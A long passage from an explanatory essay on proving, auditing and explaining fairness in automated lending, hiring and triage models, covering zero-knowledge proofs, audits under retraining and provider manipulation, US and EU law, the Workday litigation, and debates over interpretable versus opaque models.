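An auditor may not even need to see the parameters. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses one to prove a limit on a secret model's gap between groups. It calculates this limit from the model's weights and two facts about each input: how far apart the groups' averages are, and how far individuals can be from their group's average. The first fact is enough for a linear score, but the calculation for a neural network, which is not linear, needs both.

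The largest model tested with FairZK had 47 million parameters, and the proof took 343 seconds. FairZK reports that an earlier system took several minutes for a network with 130 parameters, although that system proved a different property, about individuals. *Certified but Private* (2026), which presents a competing system for properties of individual decisions, describes FairZK's limits as weaker. Those limits also apply to average scores, and approval rates can differ by more once the lender sets a threshold. The facts about the inputs can come from a census, but loan applicants may not resemble the general population.

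### When the applicants or the software change

The flip property depends only on the model, so a proof of it still holds when different people apply, as long as their details stay within the ranges the verifier checked. A guarantee about approval or error rates also depends on who applies. For example, if a lender uses postcodes and proves a small gap between two groups' rates in a town where they live in the same neighbourhoods, the lender cannot rely on that proof in a town where they live apart.

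A proof also covers only the formula that the verifier received. If Fairify cannot settle a block in time, it can remove neurons that almost never matter. The proof then applies only to the trimmed network, so Biswas and Rajan suggest using that network in production. A proof about a loan model also does not cover separate software that fills in missing incomes or a loan officer's decision to override the score.

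### When the lender retrains the model

Retraining produces a new formula, so even a proof of the flip property no longer applies unless the lender repeats the proof or uses a training method that preserves the property. Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a full audit can take several months, and the owner may want to update the model in that time. An earlier proposal allowed only updates that left the decisions on the audited cases unchanged, but it required so many of these cases that the new model had to be almost the same as the old one.

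Ajarra and Basu instead have the owner tell the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor receives a random sample of the current model's decisions, estimates the gap in selection rates, and looks for planned models with the same gap. The auditor has to find one such model in the weaker version of the task and all of them in the stronger version. They prove that both versions are possible with enough data if the set of planned models is finite, but not for every infinite set.

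In the lending example, an auditor could use the same idea to approve updates in advance. Vetting 50 planned versions at once, with 10,000 applicants from each group, would raise the margin from 1.7 to 2.6 points, a modest increase for avoiding 50 audits. However, if the old gap was unacceptable, a model that keeps it is also unacceptable, and a smaller group can be treated worse even when the overall gap stays the same. The approval also does not cover updates the lender did not foresee or a different population of applicants.

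### Is the audited model the one in use?

A provider that recognises an audit may answer the auditor's queries differently from real applications. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose a safeguard that hides which queries count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases.
2. The provider records a decision for every case and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that makes any later change to the decisions detectable.
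3. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves those decisions through an encrypted query, so the provider cannot tell which ones the auditor read.
4. The auditor compares selection rates between groups in the subset.

The auditor also includes some check cases whose real decisions it already knows, perhaps from using the provider's public service. Let s be the share of recorded decisions that are false and q the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check case. Then k check cases expose at least one false decision with probability

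1 − (1 − qs)ᵏ.

If 5 per cent of the decisions are false and q is 0.8, the chance of exposing the provider is 56 per cent with 20 check cases and 87 per cent with 50. The protocol helps because a provider that cannot tell which cases count would have to falsify many more decisions to pass. In experiments with data on credit cards, defendants and hate speech, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But where the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 check cases.

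Retrieval is fast, taking between a millisecond and four seconds per decision, depending on the size of the database. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size. The digest shows only that the provider did not alter its answers after recording them, so the check cases are the only link to the service that real applicants use.

A stronger link would tie each decision to the audited model. In the design of Zhang and colleagues, the lender publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model without revealing it, and proves the fairness limit for that model. The lender can then prove that the same model made each later decision, so a refused applicant could check that the lender had not switched models. Zhang and colleagues built only the fairness proof and left the proofs of individual decisions to other systems.

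Such proofs can be slow for large models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters. The average position in the pymetrics data had 2,404 applications, and proving the decisions on all of them at that speed would take 25 days. A regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. Godinot and colleagues describe a protocol by Franzese and co-authors (2025) that checks fairness on the data a model receives in use, which would also help when the mix of applicants changes.

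### Explanations go out of date too

Replacing proofs with explanations would not avoid these problems. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an explanation for one model and one input. A low income and two missed payments might guarantee a refusal under a lender's March model, but not under the version it retrained in April. Caraker and colleagues found that retraining can also change which input SHAP ranks first.

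An explanation can change even if the model does not. Because SHAP compares an applicant with the average, its attributions depend on who else applies. If the average score is 0.6, the attributions for someone who scores 0.4 add up to −0.2. If weaker applicants later bring the average down to 0.5, the attributions for the same score add up to −0.1. A regulator that keeps a lender's explanations on file would therefore need to know which model and which applicants they came from. It would also need a commitment or check cases to confirm that the lender still uses that model.

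## Do laws ask for reasons, for test results or for both?

Most laws on automated decisions require either reasons or tests, and few connect the two. A US lender that refuses someone a credit card must tell them why. An employer in New York City that screens applicants with software must publish how often the software selects people from each group. Discrimination law mostly requires neither reasons nor tests in advance, but once someone sues, it determines what each side has to prove.

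### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US law against discrimination in lending, entitles applicants to the specific reasons they were refused. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. It has to name the main factors, and these must be factors its system scored.

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts at least two ways of choosing those factors. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 100 points and a refused applicant scored 75:

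| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average near the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Years in the job | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| Repayment history | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 130 | 100 |

The first method gives the main reason as years in the job, where the applicant is 25 points behind. The second gives it as repayment history, where the applicant is 15 points behind. Both answers describe the model correctly, but neither compares group A with group B.

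In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. According to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), using a model may itself break the law if the model is so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone. Many lenders use a sample form that lists common reasons for refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on this form if it was not the real one.

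The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a Federal Register (2025) notice that also covered dozens of other documents. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review. The duty to give reasons survives because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, not from the guidance, which was never binding. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists changes only on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, so lenders with complex models have gained no exemption from that duty.

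Congress hoped that the notices would reduce discrimination. The Senate committee behind the 1976 version of the act reasoned that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. That makes sense for a loan officer who would have to invent a false reason. It works less well for a lender whose model uses a proxy for a protected trait without anyone noticing, because that lender can honestly give "length of residence" as its reason.

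### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated them as a poor risk.

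The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues proposed.

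A company that withholds information from a customer as a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The Court tied the explanation to the person's right to contest the decision. Someone who learns that the credit check used an old address can have the address corrected.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The GDPR right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, although the Court has treated a credit score as such a decision where a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 extends to decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. It applies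 only where other EU law does not already give the person this right.

### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, but the law doesn't require anyone to explain how the tool turns them into a score.

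Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although it would be giving rejected applicants useful evidence for a discrimination claim. That risk may be one reason so few employers publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

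Enforcement has been weak. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but New York State's comptroller criticised the city's efforts in a December 2025 audit. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

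Even an employer that complies may publish figures that reveal little about its own hiring. The city's rules let a vendor give an auditor data from many employers at once. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data, however small their share of the total. Such an audit can miss adverse impact in individual jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in the pymetrics records only when they separated the positions. A better rule would require results for each job with enough applicants.

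### The AI Act's duties on data

Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to prevent them. It doesn't specify how to measure bias or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. It covers the data rather than the decisions, so a developer could examine its data carefully and still release a model with unequal error rates, as Amsterdam nearly did.

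The article does ease one obstacle to testing by letting developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, provided that other data would not work and they follow strict safeguards. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. The AI Act therefore requires both examination and some understanding, but it does not make either proof that a system is unbiased.

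These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has reportedly postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring and credit. It is less clear whether the delay affects the right to an explanation in Article 86. The European Commission originally proposed delaying the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk and sets their duties, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Lawyers could argue that the right already applies, or that it cannot apply until the classification does.

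### Who has to prove what

Discrimination law usually leaves the parties to choose their evidence, so a great deal depends on who has to persuade the court. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on job discrimination, a disparate impact case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
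3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its purpose.

Results can be enough for the first step. The applicant normally has to identify which part of the hiring process causes the harm, but Title VII makes an exception if the parts cannot be separated for analysis. An applicant could therefore challenge an opaque model as a whole without knowing which input produces the gap.

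People disagree about whether the second step requires an explanation. Federal guidelines from 1978 let an employer defend a selection test by showing a statistically significant relationship between its scores and job performance. Under that approach, an employer could defend a model that nobody understands if its scores predicted job performance.

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, use an invented court's judgment to argue that an employer should have to show why its model's scores correlate with job performance, not just that they do. An employer that could not show this would lose the case. They worry that the model may be identifying members of the protected group indirectly, and that group membership may correlate with measured performance for bad reasons.

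Suppose an employer has 200 workers from group A and 200 from group B, and the groups are equally good at the job. Biased supervisors rate 140 workers in A as satisfactory but only 100 in B. A model with a hidden rule that recommends everyone in A and nobody in B will appear to predict performance, because 70 per cent of the workers it recommends have satisfactory ratings, against 50 per cent of the rest. With 400 workers, this difference is far too large to attribute to chance, so the model would pass a simple significance test.

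An explanation could expose this model, but so could a better test. An auditor who checked each group separately would see that the model gives everyone in a group the same answer, so it cannot distinguish good workers from bad ones. A subtler model might distinguish them to some extent within each group and still rely partly on the supervisors' prejudice. To detect that, the employer would need a measure of performance that did not come from those supervisors, which an explanation of the model would not provide.

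The proposal is more convincing as a rule about who bears the burden of explanation than as a claim about how to detect bias. The employer chose the model and usually has the best access to it, so it seems fair that they should bear the consequences of not understanding it. But a court would have to be strict about what counts as an explanation. An employer whose model favours lacrosse players could say that lacrosse teaches teamwork, which sounds reasonable but might have nothing to do with why the model works.

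European law has had a similar rule for decades. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if workers could not understand a pay system and women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. The women needed a comparison of results to shift the burden of proof. EU equality directives now shift it more generally, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination.

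US age discrimination law gives employers an easier defence, because they have to prove only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. But this defence may call for more explanation, since a court can hardly decide whether a factor is reasonable until the employer has named it.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the US government has been trying to remove disparate-impact claims, which can begin from results alone. Executive Order 14281, which the CFPB quotes in its 2026 rule, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB then concluded that ECOA does not authorise such claims, mainly arguing that the law has no language referring to the effects of an action. In the bureau's reading, the laws on employment, age and housing under which the Supreme Court has allowed these claims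 do have such language.

Opponents pointed to the 1976 Senate report, in which the committee wrote that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and should follow the employment cases on burdens of proof. They also warned that the change would matter most for automated credit models, where intent is hard to prove. The bureau answered that the law's text outweighs the report. It added that fear of liability might lead lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies. Opponents replied that the bureau had given no example of this.

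The rule took effect in July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have challenged it in court but did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). In a similar move, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

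ECOA still prohibits disparate treatment, including some use of proxies. Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* quotes the proposed rule, which the bureau later adopted unchanged. The rule prohibits neutral criteria only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. The lender described earlier relied on postcode, which produced a gap of 0.26 between the groups' average scores. If its software learned the weight on postcode from past repayments and nobody meant to exclude group B, the lender complies with the new rule however large the gap, but if a manager chose postcode in order to exclude group B, the lender breaks the rule, even though the model may be identical.

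Evidence about how a model decides therefore becomes more important, but it can prove only part of the case because it cannot show why someone chose an input. According to Venable, the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Explanations may be more useful for testing the reason a defendant gives for its decision. In many US disparate treatment cases, the employer or lender must state a legitimate reason, and the claimant then tries to prove that reason false. If an employer says it rejected someone for lack of experience, but a faithful explanation shows that its model ignores experience, the claimant has a strong argument. Comparisons between groups can also support a claim that the stated reason is a pretext. One industry commenter on the CFPB's rule acknowledged that parts of a disparate impact case could serve as evidence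 of disparate treatment.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. Some states are also moving in the opposite direction from the order. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California's regulators hold that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring. The state's employment rules also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim.

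### Where the Workday litigation stands

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most closely watched American case on these questions. Workday sells recruitment software that can compare applicants with job postings. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 after companies that used the software had rejected him more than 100 times. According to HR Dive, he inferred that the rejections were automated because many came immediately or in the middle of the night. He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, age, sex and disability.

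In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go ahead as a provisional collective action, which people aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at this stage as a low bar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that courts examine the case much more closely after the parties have exchanged evidence. In March 2026, Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She later refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

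One disability claim depended on an account of how the software worked. HR Dive (2026) reported that Lin dismissed it in March because the plaintiffs had alleged no facts about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. She let the claim proceed in June, after they alleged that the tools picked up medical leave, employment gaps and patterns typical of treatment and recovery. The plaintiffs had not yet proved that the tools used any of these signals, but they could not continue without naming a possible mechanism.

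The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting test results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias without showing the plaintiffs what it found. Maatman, Brown and Underwood conclude in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that companies should have their lawyers direct such tests. The judge also held that Workday had to produce certain reports on its own workforce, but not its customers' data on applicants.

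On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to reject the proposed class actions, which could include millions of applicants, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of those people. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

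Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to inferring from a rejection that an algorithm was responsible. But the comparison is a poor test of outcomes, because people who joined a lawsuit over their rejections are not a random sample of applicants, and their accounts are not enough to tell whether the features lowered older applicants' chances.

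Workday publicly defends its technology by saying that it looks only at job qualifications and not at traits such as race, age or disability. If true, that would largely answer a claim of direct disparate treatment, but not a claim of disparate impact. The hearing on both of Workday's requests is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### Evidence about bias, or something owed to a person?

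| Legal duty or claim | What it requires | Role of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| US credit refusal notice | Main reasons for one refusal | Owed to the applicant, and meant to deter discrimination |
| GDPR | How a person's data led to the result | Owed to the person, so that they can contest it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Owed to the person |
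| AI Act, Article 10 | Examination of the data for bias | Not required |
| Local Law 144 | Published impact ratios | Not required, beyond naming the traits assessed |
| US disparate impact claim | Proof of unequal results, then a justification | Evidence, mainly for the defence |
| US disparate treatment claim | Proof of a decision made because of a protected attribute | Evidence for either side |

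None of these laws treats an explanation as proof that a system is unbiased. The laws that entitle individuals to reasons do not require anyone to compare groups. The audit law does require that comparison, but it does not entitle candidates to know why they were rejected.

The reasons that lenders must give individuals can still become evidence if enough people share them. Suppose refused applicants from group B pool their credit notices and find that most list "length of residence" as the main reason, while few notices to group A do. The applicants would then know which rule to challenge and which data to ask the court for. They would not yet have shown that the lender discriminates, because they would know nothing about the people it approved.

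## When is it defensible to use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions?

Rudin thinks an organisation should almost never use a model that nobody can understand for high-stakes decisions. Others think good enough test results can justify it, as they do for drugs. Legal duties to give reasons or publish test results do not settle this disagreement.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She also argues that a readable model can usually predict just as well, at least on structured data with meaningful inputs. If both claims are right, an organisation that chooses an opaque model takes on a risk for nothing in return. The claim about accuracy matters more, because a hospital might reasonably accept a model with a poor explanation, or none, if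 it saved more lives.

Her main evidence is the three-rule model for predicting rearrest, whose true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A program called CORELS produced it from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- any age with more than three prior offences.

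It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Problems like this are hard to compute, but CORELS can discard most lists without checking them, and it found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

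CORELS's match with COMPAS is weaker evidence against complex models than it seems, because COMPAS is secret rather than too complex to follow. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks its documentation shows that people could read it if its owner published it. Her better evidence is that standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predict rearrest about equally well for many types of crime. A short rule list also needs fewer entries, which leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain an error.

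The CORELS list may be biased. Its first rule treats men and women differently, and its other inputs correlate with race. Someone would still have to count its errors by race, as Amsterdam had to count the errors of its readable welfare model. But a defence lawyer can see the rule about young men and object to it.

The penalty on rules can also hurt small groups. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of defendants, and an extra rule would correct the predictions for a tenth of them. The rule would lower the overall error rate by only half a percentage point, less than the one-point penalty at λ = 0.01, so CORELS would leave it out. A readable model can therefore match an opaque one's overall accuracy and still be less accurate for a minority.

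### Where readable models are as accurate

Recent work mostly supports Rudin on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan records). *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that matched XGBoost, a popular opaque method, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three others. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a comparison on 16 drug research tasks, in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than readable ones. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability.

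The closest match is the method in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), which averaged 82.88 per cent accuracy on 55 datasets, within 0.2 per cent of the opaque model it modifies. Each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and anyone can inspect the weights. But an opaque network still determines which past cases count as similar, so a lender could see that an applicant resembled a dozen people who defaulted, but not whether they were alike in their debts or their postcodes. Madsen and colleagues criticise this kind of partial readability.

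Even a small loss of accuracy can matter, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points would mean 2,000 more errors in a million decisions. Readable models can also take more work to build, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that those designed to be as sparse as possible took significantly longer to train. But reading a model can help people improve it. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. But interpreting the results exposed problems in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions significantly.

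For text and images, the claim has much less support. Rudin writes that designers can build some forms of readability into image models without losing accuracy, but Madsen and colleagues see few successes. They note that companies without specialist staff must choose between basic readable models, which are not competitive, and ready-made opaque ones, such as language models. A model that reads CVs or X-rays has no short list of meaningful inputs to put on a scorecard.

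Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This would probably rule out opaque tools that predict rearrest, and possibly opaque credit scores, but few systems that process text. She also suggests a milder rule, under which anyone who introduces an opaque model must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems hard to object to, and it would be more useful if it required results for each group. She allows that some applications may need an opaque model, though she has not come across such an application.

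### Reliability instead of understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies people's moods. They rely on evidence that the drugs work. Plausible explanations, on the other hand, can be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials disproved the theory. Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to reach them.

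Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, call their version of this view computational reliabilism. A doctor may trust a model's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for this:

- checks of the model against known solutions and experimental data;
- checks that its results do not depend on some arbitrary feature of its design;
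- its record of success and failure in use;
- the judgement of experts.

One objection to relying on explanation tools is that a doctor who trusts a tool's explanation of a model needs some reason to trust the tool. This objection applies to post-hoc explanations but not to a model that people can read directly.

A model can be reliable on average and still be unreliable for a particular group. If group B makes up a tenth of patients, a model that is right for 95 per cent of everyone could be right for 96.5 per cent of group A and only 81.5 per cent of group B. But someone who defends opaque models on the grounds of reliability can accept this and require separate evidence for each group. Similarly, if a drug trial enrolled very few women, the remedy is a trial with more women, and a theory of how the drug works would be a poor substitute.

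The comparison with drugs fails in two ways. A drug's molecule doesn't change, but a vendor may retrain a model every few months. A good drug trial also measures whether patients got better, while a test of a model often measures only whether its predictions matched the recorded data. The algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs could have been perfectly reliable at predicting costs. Evidence of reliability has to concern the decision people will use the model to make, in the place where they will make it. Durán and Jongsma themselves point out that IBM's cancer system, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

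They also deny that trusting a result is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable model shows that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and the model's result doesn't determine which of them is right.

### Are people any less opaque?

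Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet. A loan officer can always give a reason for a refusal and may sincerely believe it, but may have actually decided in the first few seconds because the applicant looked scruffy. They support a right to explanation but think it should ask for the kind of reasons people give one another. For example, we can explain that Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing what happens in her brain. They criticise a House of Lords committee for demanding a "full and satisfactory explanation" from any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life, because this could prevent better systems from being used.

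Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* breaks the double standard argument into two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, worrying that AI should be more transparent is a mistake. The second premise is doubtful when the worry is bias. If applicants can't find out why a loan officer or a model refuses people, they have reason to worry about both. A bank may also use a biased model to decide every application, while a biased loan officer handles only some.

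*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, offers a better reason to prefer algorithms. Investigators can run a paired test on an algorithm by submitting two versions of the same application, which is impossible with a recruiter who remembers the first. They can also check what the designers set the algorithm to predict and which data they gave it, and so trace a gap between groups to the target, the inputs, the decision rule or existing differences among the applicants.

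These advantages depend on access, so the four researchers want the law to make organisations store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and open them to examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The plaintiffs suing Workday already face this difficulty because they cannot get its bias tests. The argument therefore supports complex models only if they are open to testing.

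Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms. One of their examples is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. An everyday explanation would be that the control system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That is accurate, but investigators also needed to know that the system relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Engineers can usually examine and change an algorithm's design, which nobody can do with a brain, so the designers bear more responsibility for the result.

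They add that some models have no everyday reasons to report. An image model might depend on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅,

where each x is the colour of a pixel, and no ordinary belief corresponds to that. They regard the higher standard as a default, which a large enough benefit could override.

Their argument is a convincing case for disclosing how a system works but a less convincing one for readable models, because an engineer could find the weakness in Boeing's design by checking how many sensors the system used. The equivalent for bias would be to check the target, the training data and the results for each group.

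### Reasons as something people are owed

*The right to explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives an argument for explanations that would still apply if a model were proved free of every bias the law covers. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a system to rate its teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and secret, and teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Even if the model had treated every racial group alike, a teacher could not have learned what to do differently or found out whether the school had credited her with the wrong class.

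Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake informed self-advocacy. People need to have their interests considered when an institution makes its rules, and to be able to plan their lives around those rules and challenge mistakes. *The Right to Explanation* limits the right to institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid. These institutions, including human bureaucracies, would have to explain their rules, the justification for them, and how the rules produce decisions. They would also have to provide free experts to explain how the system affects the population as a whole. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* bases a similar concern on people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals.

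*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) replies that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. According to a summary by MINT, a research group both are affiliated with, they find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. This seems right about explanations of a model's inner workings, which would not have helped the teachers much. The claim is harder to accept for the main grounds of a dismissal, because a teacher who doesn't know them cannot challenge a mistake.

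An institution can sometimes explain a decision without a readable model. A lender with a complex model can still give a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have led to approval. That may be enough for the applicant to plan around the decision or contest it. A lender that buys scores from a secret model it cannot rerun can't offer this explanation, so the right to reasons is a stronger argument against secrecy than against complexity.

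### An opaque triage model in a hospital

Consider an invented emergency department where nurses decide which patients see a doctor first. A vendor offers a neural network that reads vital signs, medical records and the nurse's notes, and estimates the probability that a patient will need intensive care within a day. The hospital runs the model silently for a year, recording its scores without showing them to staff. It also builds a readable scorecard from a few vital signs and the patient's age. Afterwards, independent doctors identify the 3,000 patients who were critically ill on arrival, 300 of them from group B. Suppose the nurses, the scorecard and the network each marked the same number of patients as urgent:

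| Method | Critically ill patients marked urgent, group A | Critically ill patients marked urgent, group B | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 85% | 78% | 2,529 |
| Readable scorecard | 88% | 88% | 2,640 |
| Opaque network | 92% | 84% | 2,736 |

The network finds the most patients and does better than the nurses in both groups. It also has the widest gap between the groups, at 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. The hospital has to consider other kinds of bias too:

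| Possible bias | Evidence that bears on it | What remains unknown | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing more critically ill patients in one group | The silent run, by group | Gaps in very small groups, and how staff will respond to the scores | Limited rollout, then monitoring by group |
| A target that understates one group's needs | Doctors who judge illness without seeing the score or the patient's group | Illness that nobody recorded | Regular reviews of a random sample |
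| A device that misreads one group | Comparison with a more accurate test | Errors in patients who never had the better test | A better device, and nurses who can raise a patient's priority |
| A response to names or wording in the notes | Paired tests | Cues that nobody changed | Removing names, and new tests after each update |
| A bias nobody has thought of | A trial at another hospital, reports from staff, explanations used as leads | How many such biases there are | Appeal and withdrawal |

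The target needs the most care. The network learned from past admissions to intensive care, so if doctors admitted patients from group B less readily, it will have learned to do the same. Treatment can also distort the target. Caruana et al. (2015) describe a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated people with asthma as less likely to die. In the records they did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment kept them alive. Using the scores to decide who could wait would have put people with asthma in danger.

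Comparing predictions with recorded deaths would not have exposed the problem, since the predictions were correct. Caruana and co-authors preferred a less accurate model whose weight on asthma they could see and change. Defenders of reliability can reply that nobody had tested the network for deciding who could safely wait. Both points seem right. A doctor reading the model could spot the danger, but showing that a triage system was safe for people with asthma would require evidence about how ill they were before treatment.

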